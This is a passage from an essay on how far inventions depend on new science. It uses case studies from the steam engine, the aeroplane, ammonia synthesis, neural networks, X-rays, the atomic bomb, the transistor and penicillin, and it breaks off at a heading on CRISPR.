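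According to Poege and colleagues' review of earlier work, Fleming and Sorenson tested their idea on 16,822 US patents granted in May and June 1990, of which 2,919 cited scientific publications. Patents that cited science received more citations from later patents, and the benefit was greatest for inventions with highly coupled components. Science may offer little help when the components are largely independent.

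This is still a correlation between two kinds of citation, but it is harder to explain away than a general premium for citing science. If lawyers padded the references of valuable patents, for example, that wouldn't make the benefit of citing science depend on how strongly the components interact. Clancy's *Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain* reviews several patent studies that use different measures and reaches a broadly similar conclusion, that science is an imperfect map that helps inventors most when they try something unfamiliar.

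Interactions between components also limit what speed alone can achieve. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* models a technology in which each component interacts with $d-1$ others. Inventors change a cluster of components at random and keep the change only if the cluster becomes cheaper. Costs fall as a power of the number of attempts, and more slowly when more components interact. In the simplest version of the model, cost after $t$ attempts is proportional to $t^{-1/d}$. A thousand times as many attempts would cut costs by a factor of 1,000 if components were independent, 10 if each interacted with two others, and only 2 if each interacted with nine others.

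So an inventor trying to improve a highly coupled design would gain more from a good theory than from a faster laboratory. The theory doesn't have to be new. Fleming and Sorenson don't separate recent science from old in their results, and an engineer can rule out a bad antenna using Maxwell's equations, which are about 160 years old. New science is necessary only where the existing theory is wrong or missing, or where nobody can calculate what it predicts.

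### Recombination has a ceiling

Theory can guide inventors to the best combination of the parts they have, but the parts themselves limit how good that combination can be. TNT, for example, releases about 4 megajoules per kilogram, and after decades of work chemists have made explosives that release perhaps twice as much. Fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 80 million megajoules, or 20 million times as much as a kilogram of TNT.

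No new molecule or arrangement of chemical explosives could close that gap, because chemical reactions rearrange the outer electrons of atoms, which releases a few electronvolts per atom. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, which is millions of times more.

The uniform distribution in the first row of the search table is a simple model of this situation. The best of $K$ candidates averages $K/(K+1)$ of the maximum, so after 99 tests it averages 99%, and further testing can add only the last 1%. If a discovery then doubles the maximum, the first candidate tested afterward will on average be as good as the best possible candidate before the discovery. That is why the first atomic bombs could be so inefficient and still be thousands of times more powerful than any conventional bomb.

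Lamps are a less extreme example. Youn and colleagues use the incandescent bulb as an example of recombination because it joins electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. But a filament gives off most of its energy as heat. A hotter filament would be more efficient, but even at tungsten's melting point it would produce only about 50 lumens per watt. The best white LEDs produce more than 200 because their light comes from electrons changing energy levels in a semiconductor instead of from heat.

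The LED also shows that a field's limit can rise without a recent discovery. The engineer Henry Round reported in 1907 that a crystal gave off light when it carried a current, more than 80 years before LEDs were good enough to light a room. For most of that time, the phenomenon had been published but inventors lacked a material that produced enough light of the right colours. When people say that a field has reached its limit, they usually mean the limit of the phenomena it currently uses, and a known phenomenon from another field may have a much higher limit.

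The ceiling argument is strongest when performance depends on a single physical quantity, such as energy per kilogram, and existing designs are already close to the maximum. It is much weaker when designs are far below the maximum, because an engineer who can make a product ten times cheaper within the existing limits doesn't need a discovery that would raise those limits.

Charles Jones would describe this differently. In his model, one fixed distribution covers every past and future technology, and a discovery is just another ingredient that makes new recipes possible. He notes that nobody could have invented the smartphone before telephones, radio and semiconductors. In that sense every invention is a recombination, including the atomic bomb. But this doesn't weaken the ceiling argument, because inventors can only use the ingredients they have. Before 1939 they didn't have fission, and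 better combinations of explosives couldn't have made up for it.

The discovery of nuclear fission came partly from another kind of recombination. Hahn and Strassmann used a neutron source, uranium and standard methods for separating radioactive elements, all of which already existed. They thought they were making radium and were surprised to find barium, a much lighter element. Someone looking for more powerful explosives would have had no reason to try that experiment.

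## Inventions built on old or missing science

Clever engineering could not have replaced the discovery of fission. For many other transformative inventions, the inventors already knew of the phenomenon but lacked a theory of the device, reliable measurements or a material that could survive inside it, and they often built the device anyway.

| Invention | Newest science it needed | First working version | Lag (years) | When someone explained it |
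| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam engine | Pressure of the air, 1643 | 1712 | 69 | 1824 to about 1850 |
| Aeroplane | Lift from a fixed wing, about 1810 | 1903 | about 93 | 1902 to 1918 |
| Ammonia synthesis | Theory of chemical equilibrium, 1884, or Nernst's theorem, 1906 | 1909 | 25 or 3 | 1970s and 1980s, for the catalyst |
| Large neural networks | Training by backpropagation, 1986 | 2012 | 26 | Only partly, as of late 2026 |

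The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has claimed that most of the important inventions since the mid-nineteenth century were in use long before anyone understood why they worked. He also argues, in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1999), that attempts to improve a technique soon run into diminishing returns when people know little about why it works. If both claims were true without qualification, most important inventions should have stopped improving soon after they appeared and stayed that way until somebody explained them.

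### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines using the pressure of the air. Each stroke had four steps:

1. Steam fills a cylinder underneath a piston.
2. A spray of cold water condenses the steam, which leaves a partial vacuum.
3. The air above pushes the piston down, and a rocking beam lifts the pump rod at its other end.
4. Fresh steam enters, and the weight of the pump rod pulls the piston back up.

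The 1712 engine had a cylinder 21 inches (0.53 metres) across. With a perfect vacuum, the force on the piston would have been

$$F = pA \approx 101{,}000 \times 0.223 \approx 22{,}600 \text{ newtons}$$

or about the weight of 2.3 tonnes. The real vacuum was poor, so the engine probably got around half of that.

Evangelista Torricelli discovered air pressure in 1643, and Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump. In *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) traces Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707 to their work. People had known even earlier that condensing steam leaves a vacuum, and Giambattista della Porta described a device based on this in 1601. But nobody yet had a theory of how heat becomes work. Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of one in 1824, and physicists completed it around 1850.

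Historians disagree about what this sequence shows. According to Nuvolari's *Innovation as economic history* (2026), the consensus was long that science had contributed very little to the Industrial Revolution. On this view, the steam engine contributed more to science than it drew from it, since Carnot's work followed a debate about low- and high-pressure engines. Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas* describes historians of science who attribute the engine to tinkering, but sides with Mokyr. He accepts that thermodynamics came later, but argues that the engine depended on seventeenth-century work on air pressure.

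The two camps are partly talking about different science, one about heat and the other about air. Their real disagreement is over whether Newcomen needed Torricelli's work on air pressure. Newcomen was an ironmonger from Devon, and Mokyr says only that the idea "filtered down" to him. In Mokyr's favour, it would be odd to spray cold water on steam unless you expected the resulting vacuum to move the piston. Someone who had only watched a boiling pot would have tried to make the steam push. But the older belief that nature abhors a vacuum could have led to the same experiment, since it also implies that the piston should come down. The newer theory added a way to calculate the force, but a builder could also have measured it by trying a few cylinders. So the physics of air very probably made the engine arrive earlier, but it is hard to show that nobody could have built one without it.

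James Watt's 1765 improvement to the steam engine is a clearer example of an invention made before the relevant theory existed. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, he noticed that each stroke used several times more steam than the cylinder could hold. The cold water sprayed in to condense the steam also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. Watt added a separate condenser that stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot, which cut fuel use by more than half.

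Watt's friend Joseph Black had recently discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting any hotter. If Watt had needed that discovery, his engine would count as an invention that relied on new science. But he later denied that it gave him the idea, and the remedy only required noticing that every stroke heated the metal and cooled it again. He did give earlier science some credit in a letter that Nuvolari quotes, where he attributed his firm's success to "the accurate philosophy of the last age" and to the enterprise and wealth of his own age.

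Carnot's theory, in its finished form, gives an upper limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. With steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin), the limit is

$$1 - \frac{313}{373} \approx 16\%$$

Newcomen's engines were less than 1% efficient, and Watt's early ones perhaps 3%. Both were so far below the theoretical limit that an inventor could make large improvements just by finding where heat was being wasted. Early users could also afford the waste, because most of the engines pumped out coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Nuvolari describes the economic historian Robert Allen's argument that cheap energy and high wages made steam power profitable in Britain well before it was profitable elsewhere.

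### The aeroplane

Orville and Wilbur Wright started with a good deal of published knowledge. George Cayley laid out the fundamentals of fixed-wing flight in the early nineteenth century, and the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal published measurements of the lift from curved wings in 1889. As Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* points out, nobody could have built an aeroplane before the internal combustion engine, but these engines had been on sale since the 1860s.

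To predict lift in pounds, the brothers used the formula

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C$$

where $S$ is the wing area in square feet, $V$ the speed in miles per hour and $C$ a coefficient from Lilienthal's tables. The constant $k$ is the drag on a flat plate of one square foot moving at one mile per hour. They took it to be 0.005, a value that, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, other people had derived from a 1759 paper by the engineer John Smeaton.

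Their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they expected, NASA reports. They worked out from their own flights that $k$ should be about 0.0033, and NASA's modern calculation gives 0.00327. Correcting $k$ from 0.005 to 0.0033 reduces the predicted lift to 66% of the original figure, so something else must also have cut the lift by about half. Published values of $k$ ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, so lower figures were already in print, but nobody could tell which to believe.

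The Wrights decided to measure lift themselves. They first mounted a small wing and a flat plate on a spare bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to a bicycle's handlebars and rode through Dayton to make a wind. They couldn't control the conditions well enough, so they built a wind tunnel out of a box and a fan, with one balance for lift and another for drag. Between September and December 1901 they made 100 to 200 model wings from strips of steel. They picked about 30 for careful tests and changed one feature at a time. They used the results to design their 1902 glider and the propellers of the 1903 aeroplane.

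According to Centennial of Flight's *The impact of the tunnel*, these tests revealed inaccuracies in Lilienthal's data. That is slightly unfair, because Lilienthal had measured a longer, narrower wing than the Wrights were flying. His table would have misled them even if every number in it had been right.

The theory of lift came too late to help. Martin Kutta published a first calculation in 1902, which the Wrights didn't use. Ludwig Prandtl had a practical theory for real wings by 1918. He worked at Göttingen, which *Invention* describes as an important centre of aeronautical research before the First World War. In a simple version of his theory, the lift at a given angle is proportional to $A/(A+2)$, where $A$ is the wing's span divided by its width. Lilienthal's test wing had an $A$ of about 6.5 and the 1901 glider about 3.3:

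$$\frac{3.3/5.3}{6.5/8.5} \approx 0.81$$

So the glider's stubby wings alone would have made its lift nearly a fifth lower than the value in the tables. The Wrights learned from their wind tunnel tests, without the formula, to avoid this, and gave the 1902 glider wings more than six times as long as they were wide.

Their other main advance, the control system, needed even less science. Lilienthal had steered by shifting his weight, and he died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights twisted the wings instead, so that one side lifted more than the other and the machine banked. In tests, the side with more lift also had more drag, which swung the nose the wrong way. In 1902 they fixed this by adding a movable rudder and linking it to the wing controls. Their main patent covered this control system, not the engine or the shape of the wings.

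The aeroplane therefore counts as an invention from known principles, though the case is weaker for its curved wing. Cayley had already noticed that curved surfaces lift better, so it seems more reasonable to treat Lilienthal's tables as new measurements of an old effect. If the extra lift is instead a separate phenomenon that dates from Lilienthal's book, the lag is only 14 years.

### Ammonia synthesis

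Ammonia is the basis of nitrogen fertiliser and can also be used to make explosives. In the early 1900s, farmers got most of their nitrogen fertiliser from Chilean saltpetre and the by-products of coke ovens, and chemists were looking for a way to make ammonia directly from its elements:

$$\text{N}_2 + 3\text{H}_2 \rightleftharpoons 2\text{NH}_3$$

Fritz Haber's first results, from 1905, were discouraging. At about 1,000°C, only 0.012% of the gas was ammonia once the reaction reached equilibrium, and later measurements were even lower.

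Theory offered a way forward. The reaction turns four volumes of gas into two, so higher pressure favours ammonia. It also gives off heat, so higher temperature favours the separate elements. If $K$ is the equilibrium constant at a given temperature, $P$ the pressure in atmospheres and $x$ the fraction of ammonia, then as long as $x$ is small

$$x \approx 0.32\sqrt{K}\,P$$

At 500°C this gives a yield of about 0.13% at ordinary pressure. At 200 atmospheres the true yield is about 17%, somewhat less than 200 times as much because the approximation fails once a lot of gas has reacted. A lower temperature would raise the yield further, but the reaction becomes too slow below about 500°C. *Award ceremony speech* (Ekstrand, 1920) uses the same reasoning to arrive at about 500°C and 150 to 200 atmospheres.

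How new this theory was depends on which part Haber needed. By 1884 chemists had rules for how pressure and temperature affect the balance of a reaction. But according to *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022), they could calculate only how the balance changed with temperature, and had to measure the reaction itself to find where the balance lay. In 1906 Walther Nernst published a theorem that let them calculate this from the heat properties of the pure substances. His figures disagreed with Haber's, and at a meeting in 1907 he called Haber's numbers "very inaccurate" and urged him to repeat the work at higher pressure. Haber already knew that higher pressure would help, but had avoided it because of technical difficulties.

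Johnson considers this exchange vital to the breakthrough. It may well have been, but Haber could have got the same numbers by measuring more carefully, so the theorem probably saved time rather than making the process possible. The theorem also reassured the chemical company BASF that his figures were now right. On 2 July 1909, Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol delivered a working laboratory apparatus to the company.

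Theory was much less help with the catalyst, the material that speeds up the reaction. Chemists knew that catalysts existed but not how they worked, and they were easily misled. Wilhelm Ostwald thought he had made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in 1900, until the BASF chemist Carl Bosch found that the nitrogen had come from Ostwald's iron catalyst. Haber got good results with osmium and uranium, but uranium was expensive and osmium was scarce. *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (Bosch, 1932) puts the world's supply of osmium, which BASF had bought up, at a few kilograms.

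So Alwin Mittasch's group at BASF tested everything it could. Johnson says it tested more than 20,000 materials, but Bosch counted 20,000 tests, which is more believable because the group would have tested promising mixtures repeatedly. At the 50 to 100 materials a week Johnson reports, 20,000 tests would take roughly four to eight years. The group found good catalysts long before it finished. The best compromise was iron with small amounts of alumina and alkali. Haber wrote to BASF in 1910 that iron, which they had tried hundreds of times in pure form, worked when it was impure.

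The reactor was a third problem. The first two tubes Bosch tried in a small production reactor each burst after 80 hours. He had trained as a metallurgist, so he examined the steel under a microscope and found that hydrogen had penetrated it and removed the carbon that made it strong. He tried other metals, but most of the affordable ones also failed or let the hydrogen through. He then lined a strong steel tube with a thin layer of soft steel and drilled holes in the outer tube, so that any hydrogen that seeped through the lining could escape before it did damage.

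Bosch first thought the hydrogen had formed a brittle alloy with the iron. Later studies showed that most of the cracking came from methane trapped in the steel. His design worked either way, because it required knowing only that hydrogen was getting into the steel.

Ammonia synthesis, for which BASF opened its first plant in 1913, is a mixed case. The reaction conditions came from theory that was 25 years old, or three years old if Haber needed Nernst's work. The catalyst came from trial and error, and the reactor came from engineering. If science less than 50 years old counts as new, the theory would be new either way.

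### Large neural networks

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations that combine input numbers with adjustable weights. To train it, a computer makes a prediction, measures the error $E$, works out how $E$ would change if each weight $w$ were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

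where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The calculus dates from the seventeenth century, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy described this kind of downhill search in 1847. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, an efficient way of calculating all the derivatives at once, could train networks with several layers.

For about the next 25 years, the main obstacles were a lack of computing power and data. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained a network with 60 million weights on two graphics chips designed for video games, and it won a well-known image recognition contest. Language was harder because the networks in use read words one after another, which made the work difficult to divide among many processors. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a design that compares every word in a passage with every other at once.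 They trained their larger version on eight chips in three and a half days. The comparison method, called attention, was already about three years old, so the transformer was itself largely a recombination of existing ideas. In 2020 OpenAI trained a transformer with 175 billion weights.

Without a theory of how good a larger network would be, builders relied on measured trends. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error fell roughly as the number of weights to the power −0.076. Ten times as many weights would therefore multiply the error by

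$$10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$$

Like the Wrights' first value of $k$, the early rules misled people, implying that most of any extra computing power should go into bigger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training text mattered just as much. Their model with 70 billion weights took about as much computation to train as an earlier one with 280 billion, but it performed better because they trained it on more than four times as much text.

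As of 2026, engineers can build neural networks much better than they can explain them. They know every calculation a network performs, but not why training so often finds weights that also work on new examples. A 2016 experiment showed that standard image networks could memorise random labels, so their success on new images couldn't be due to an inability to memorise. In 2020, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, published a paper on small changes that improved its results. He offered no explanation for why they worked and credited "divine benevolence". Researchers have since learned to identify some of what happens inside large models, but nobody can fully explain how one reaches its answers.

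Large neural networks count as an invention from known principles at the 20-year cut-off. At 50 years they would count as new science, because backpropagation would be recent enough to qualify. The models built since 2020 arguably rely on new science even at 20 years, since they exploit the steady improvement with size, but researchers discovered that pattern by building networks that already worked.

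### Mokyr's two claims

Mokyr claims that most important inventions worked before anyone understood them. This is harder to test than to illustrate. He gives examples, from steel converters to cancer chemotherapy, but doesn't count how many inventions fit the claim. One of his examples, canned food, predates the period, since Nicolas Appert was already preserving food in sealed jars by 1810.

It is also unclear how well an invention must be understood to count as explained. Haber understood the equilibrium of his reaction but not how his catalyst worked, and the Wrights knew how much lift a wing gave but not why. The share of inventions that count as unexplained could be almost any size, depending on how deep an explanation one requires. It seems safe to say that many inventions came before their explanations, but not that most did. An invention can also rely on new science that hasn't been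 explained yet. Doctors were using X-rays within months of their discovery in 1895, although physicists didn't establish what they were until 1912.

Mokyr also claims that inventions run into diminishing returns when nobody knows why they work. His best example is Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796. Jenner knew that it worked but not why, and nobody made a vaccine for another disease until the germ theory, some 80 years later. Citrus was likewise used against scurvy before anyone could explain its effect. The Dutch East India Company was growing citrus trees at the Cape in the mid-seventeenth century, but people kept forgetting the remedy and finding it again. In the nineteenth century the British navy replaced lemons with limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and had no way of knowing that the change mattered.

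The steam engine doesn't fit so well. In the early 1770s Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design through systematic tests, and Watt then did better still. Cornish mine owners published monthly figures for the work each engine did per bushel of coal, and the average roughly tripled between the 1810s and the 1840s. Carnot's book can have contributed little to this, since Mokyr himself notes that readers in France ignored it and that it reached Britain only second-hand. The gap of more than 50 years between Newcomen and Watt isn't clear evidence of a stall, since gaps of that length were normal for the period, according to Roots of Progress.

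Mokyr would answer that useful knowledge includes much more than theory. He admires Smeaton for asking "how much" and "under which conditions" without worrying about why. Smeaton's experiments showed that waterwheels fed from above were about two-thirds efficient and those pushed from below about one-third, which was enough to choose a design. Mokyr's point is fair, but it makes his argument hard to test. If measurements count as part of a technique's underlying knowledge, any technique that keeps improving will turn out to have had plenty of it.

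A more testable version is that missing theory stops progress when people can't easily find out whether a change has helped. Engine owners could check their coal bills, the Wrights could measure lift with a balance, and a team training a neural network gets an error score within hours or days. Jenner's successors had to wait for an outbreak and couldn't see what they were working with. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr describes how Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope lenses of 1830 let people see bacteria clearly. The improved microscope did much to end the stall.

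Explaining how an invention works may not restart progress. In the 1970s and 1980s, Gerhard Ertl and others worked out how ammonia forms on the surface of the iron catalyst, yet most plants still use a close relative of the mixture that Mittasch's group found by 1910. Plants now use much less energy per tonne of ammonia, largely because of better compressors and cheaper ways to make hydrogen.

If progress depends mainly on feedback that is easy to get, neural networks could keep improving for a long time at any task that can be scored quickly and reliably. Progress could be much slower on qualities that are hard to measure, such as how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

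## Inventions that followed a discovery within twenty years

X-ray imaging, the atomic bomb, the transistor, penicillin and CRISPR gene editing each had a working version less than 20 years after the newest science it needed was published. The steam engine and the aeroplane, by contrast, used phenomena that people had known about for generations.

| Invention | Newest science it needed | First working version | Lag | When someone explained it |
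| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray imaging | X-rays, December 1895 | January 1896, in medicine | 2 weeks | 1912 |
| Atomic bomb | Nuclear fission, January 1939 | July 1945 | 6 years | Early 1939 |
| Transistor | Quantum theory of semiconductors, 1931 | December 1947 | 16 years | 1948 to 1950 |
| Penicillin | Its effect on bacteria, 1929 | February 1941, in a patient | 12 years | 1957 to 1965 |
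| CRISPR gene editing | Programmable cutting of DNA, 2012 | January 2013, in human cells | Under 1 year | 2012 |

With a 10-year cut-off, the transistor and penicillin would count as inventions from known principles. The other three would still count as new science.

In all five cases, turning the discovery into a working invention seems to have taken much more effort than making the discovery, though how much more depends on what one counts as part of the discovery. The lags don't measure how effort was divided between the two.

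### X-ray imaging

In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, was running electricity through a Crookes tube, a glass tube containing very little air. He had covered the tube in black cardboard, yet a chemically coated screen several feet away glowed. He studied the effect for seven weeks and submitted a paper on it on 28 December.

The discovery required little beyond those seven weeks, because Röntgen used equipment that many physicists already owned. Even the photographic paper was a common laboratory item, according to PBS's *I Have Seen My Death*. The same equipment was the first X-ray machine. To photograph the bones of a hand, someone only had to rest the hand on a covered photographic plate, point the tube at it and wait a few minutes.

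People could repeat Röntgen's experiment from a newspaper report. *Rectification*, an article about a forged early radiograph, traces how the news spread. A Vienna newspaper had the story on 5 January 1896 and the New York *Sun* on 7 January. The *Sun* cut Röntgen's 84-word description of how to produce the rays to 44 words. On 11 January John Hall-Edwards, a doctor in Birmingham, used X-rays to find a needle in an associate's hand. Arthur Wright made the first documented American X-ray image at Yale on 27 January, before any American journal had printed Röntgen's paper. *Medical Imaging* counts 1,044 scientific articles on X-rays in the first year. *X-rays in 1896-1897* describes early uses outside medicine, such as detecting false gems and searching for bombs at customs.

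Making X-rays good enough for routine medicine took much longer, but it didn't require another discovery on the scale of Röntgen's. *A Contribution to the History of Japanese Education Systems for Radiological Technologists* describes a 1906 article that gave exposures of 3 to 4 minutes for a limb and 10 minutes for a chest. Different photographic plates cut these to between 5 and 60 seconds. Better tubes let doctors image thicker parts of the body, such as the spine and pelvis. Even so, *The development of musculoskeletal radiology for 100 years* describes bone imaging as fairly mature only by 1921. The most important new tube, which William Coolidge built at General Electric in 1913, used the tungsten wire he had developed for light bulbs.

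The two-week lag leaves out an earlier delay, because the equipment could make X-ray pictures at least five years before anyone discovered X-rays. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, accidentally made an X-ray picture of some coins but didn't realise what it was.

### The atomic bomb

Hahn and Strassmann identified fission in Berlin in December 1938, with apparatus that would fit on a table. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had almost certainly already split some uranium in 1934 by bombarding it with neutrons, but thought they had made a heavier element.

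Physicists saw the military use of fission almost at once. Niels Bohr warned that a bomb was possible but "it would take the entire efforts of a nation", as Mills and Mills recount. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American uranium research from 1940, was sceptical at first, and President Roosevelt approved a full-scale project only in June 1942. The government therefore committed serious money only about halfway through the six and a half years between the discovery and the first test.

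Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending up to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | $ million | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge (uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (design of the bombs) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water | 64 | 3% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

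The two sites that produced the uranium and plutonium took about 84% of the money, while Los Alamos and the general research budget together took 8%. The table doesn't separate production from research perfectly, since Oak Ridge had its own laboratory and the engineers there had to learn a great deal to get the plants running. But research comes to less than a tenth of the total even with that laboratory's $27 million included.

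Part of the expense came from building plants that separated uranium by different methods, because the project's leaders couldn't tell in advance which would work. Oak Ridge's two largest plants cost about $500 million each, more than three times as much as Los Alamos and the general research budget combined.

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). At most a couple of thousand of these employees worked at Los Alamos and its related sites. Many people left and had to be replaced, including a fifth of Hanford's construction workers in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one in every 250 Americans, worked on the project before the end of the war.

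He also mentions estimates that the Soviet Union used about 600,000 people to build its first bomb. Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and they had stolen American plans. If discovery and design had required most of the labor, the Soviet Union should have needed far fewer people than the United States. The two totals may not cover the same jobs, so a precise comparison isn't possible, but they suggest that this knowledge saved the Soviet Union little of the industrial work.

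### The stock of pre-war science

Mills and Mills, like Bush, credit the war's technology to undirected research done before it. They are surely right about the bomb, since better chemical explosives could never have matched fission. But the research they credit includes discoveries of very different ages.

Radar relied on a much older discovery. Radio waves had been in the physics journals for nearly 50 years by 1935, when the British Air Ministry was looking for a "death ray". The engineer Robert Watson-Watt therefore had a colleague, Arnold Wilkins, calculate how much radio energy it would take to give someone a fever from a kilometre away. This was far more than any existing transmitter could produce. Wilkins suggested using radio to locate aircraft instead, because he had heard post office workers complain that passing planes disturbed their transmissions.

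According to Mills and Mills, the American government spent $1.5 billion on radar, three-quarters as much as on the atomic bomb, though some of this probably paid for finished equipment. The B-29, the aircraft that dropped the bomb, used no new physics and cost about $3 billion. The full-scale bomb project began only three years after fission was discovered, but the bomb cost less than the bomber. So the newness of the science doesn't seem to explain why these projects were expensive.

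### The transistor

A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger one. It is made of a semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon that conducts electricity less well than a metal. By 1900 physicists knew that semiconductors conduct better when warm and sometimes pass current more easily in one direction, but they couldn't explain why. In 1931 the British physicist Alan Wilson published a quantum theory of semiconductors. According to *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962), the theory contained most of what anyone needed to understand semiconductors, but almost everyone missed some of the essential points.

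Bell Telephone Laboratories set up a group to study semiconductors after the war. It hoped for better components of several kinds, and the physicist William Shockley was convinced that one of them could be an amplifier. The work went roughly like this:

1. Shockley calculated that an electric field applied from outside a semiconductor should change how much current flowed through it.
2. In 1946 and 1947 the group tested this. The effect was about a thousandth of what he had predicted, and sometimes it went the wrong way.
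3. John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the inside from the field.
4. While testing Bardeen's idea, he and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal. Connecting a battery to one unexpectedly increased the current through the other. This was the first transistor.
5. To explain it, the group had to consider minority carriers, the relatively few charges in a crystal with the opposite sign to the rest. Shockley then used them to design a better transistor on paper, before anyone had built one.

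Nelson writes of this second design that "the theory was the invention". The first design was closer to an accident, though the people who found it were looking for an amplifier and recognised one. The Roots of Progress' *Shuttling between science and invention* uses Nelson's account to argue against the linear model, and the Bell work illustrates that argument well.

The lag between discovery and invention is hard to define for the transistor. Counting from Wilson's theory, it was 16 years. But nobody had observed the effect that the first transistor used until the day the device worked, so counting from that observation, there was no lag. The idea of controlling a semiconductor with an outside field was older than Wilson's theory. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld had applied for a patent on such an amplifier in 1926, though there is no good evidence that he ever got one to work. Wilson's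 theory helped the Bell group understand why the idea failed.

The discovery was cheap. Nelson puts the budget of Bell's whole solid-state group at about half a million dollars a year, and probably less than half of its scientists worked on semiconductors. The two years before the first transistor therefore cost perhaps

$$2 \times 0.5 \times \$0.5 \text{ million} = \$0.5 \text{ million}$$

at most. About 13 people played a major part at one time or another. This leaves out wartime work on radar, which had paid for methods of making very pure crystals and adding measured amounts of impurities. So some of the engineering came before the discovery, and the discovery depended on it.

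Early transistors still needed much more engineering. They could change their behaviour when someone slammed a door, and workers had to make each one by hand. Shockley's design also needed purer and more regular crystals than anyone could make at first. Gordon Teal and John Little found a way to pull single crystals out of molten germanium. William Pfann invented zone refining, which melts a narrow band of a germanium bar and moves the band slowly along it. Impurities tend to stay in the liquid, so they collect at the far end, and repeating the process removes more of them.

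Bell spent more on reliability, circuits and production than on the research that produced the transistor, and other companies spent money too. According to Project Hindsight, a transistor was of little use in a missile until the parts around it had also shrunk. When Nelson was writing, about 14 years after the invention, vacuum tube sales were still roughly double transistor sales.

Shockley's original idea eventually worked, but it took over a decade to make a silicon surface clean enough to use it. The 1959 design behind nearly all of today's transistors controls silicon with an external electric field, and a layer of oxide on the surface deals with the trapped electrons that had made his attempts fail.

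### Penicillin

In 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that bacteria weren't growing near a mould that had contaminated one of his plates. He published the finding in 1929 but couldn't purify the active substance, which was unstable. For the next ten years he sent samples of the mould to anyone who asked, but nobody turned it into a drug.

Fleming's paper is a more reasonable starting point for penicillin than the physicist John Tyndall's 1876 description of *Penicillium* mould suppressing bacteria, which would make the lag 65 years. Fleming found something more specific, a substance that killed dangerous bacteria and did little harm to animals.

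*The evolution of quality in healthcare* attributes penicillin's idle decade to a society that put industry ahead of medicine, which is too vague to be convincing. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) gives more concrete reasons. Penicillin was difficult to purify, and researchers had largely lost faith in antibacterial drugs because almost no new ones had appeared in the 20 years after the syphilis drug Salvarsan was introduced in 1910. The sulfa drugs of the mid-1930s changed their minds. Ernst Chain at Oxford then came across Fleming's paper, and his supervisor, Howard Florey, assembled a team to purify penicillin.

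In May 1940 the Oxford team infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the treated mice were alive. In February 1941 the team treated a policeman with severe abscesses. He improved within a day, but the penicillin ran out and he died a few weeks later.

That death shows what the remaining problem was. The drug worked, but the mould made very little of it. Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the problem to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which was already working on fermentation. They arrived on 14 July 1941 and work began the next day, according to USDA's *Penicillin*. Three changes raised the yield:

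- The laboratory grew the mould in corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making.
- Researchers moved production from shallow dishes to deep tanks, and stirred them and bubbled air through them.
- They found a better mould on a cantaloupe from a local market, which made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's.

In 1941 the United States didn't have enough penicillin to treat a single patient. By September 1943 it had enough for the Allied armed forces. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 7,052 billion in 1945, more than 300 times as much, according to HistoryNet. Time's wartime report *Penicillin Production* says the work involved hundreds of scientists, 21 manufacturers and $20 million worth of plants, about 1% of what the atomic bomb cost. The manufacturers sometimes competed with the Manhattan Project for equipment, according to MIT Technology Review.

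None of these practical improvements depended on understanding how penicillin kills bacteria. Biochemists worked out between 1957 and 1965 that it stops bacteria from building their cell walls.

Wartime work in the occupied Netherlands provides a rough test of whether the ten-year delay was necessary. Scientists at a yeast and alcohol company in Delft started in 1943 with only Fleming's 1929 paper to guide them. They received a collection of moulds in January 1944 and were growing their chosen one in milk bottles by July. A Swiss journal article that reached them that summer helped with the purification. They had presumably also heard that penicillin was worth pursuing, which nobody knew in 1929. Even so, a determined company could probably have had a drug in the early 1930s if anyone had been willing to pay for the attempt.

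### CRISPR gene editing

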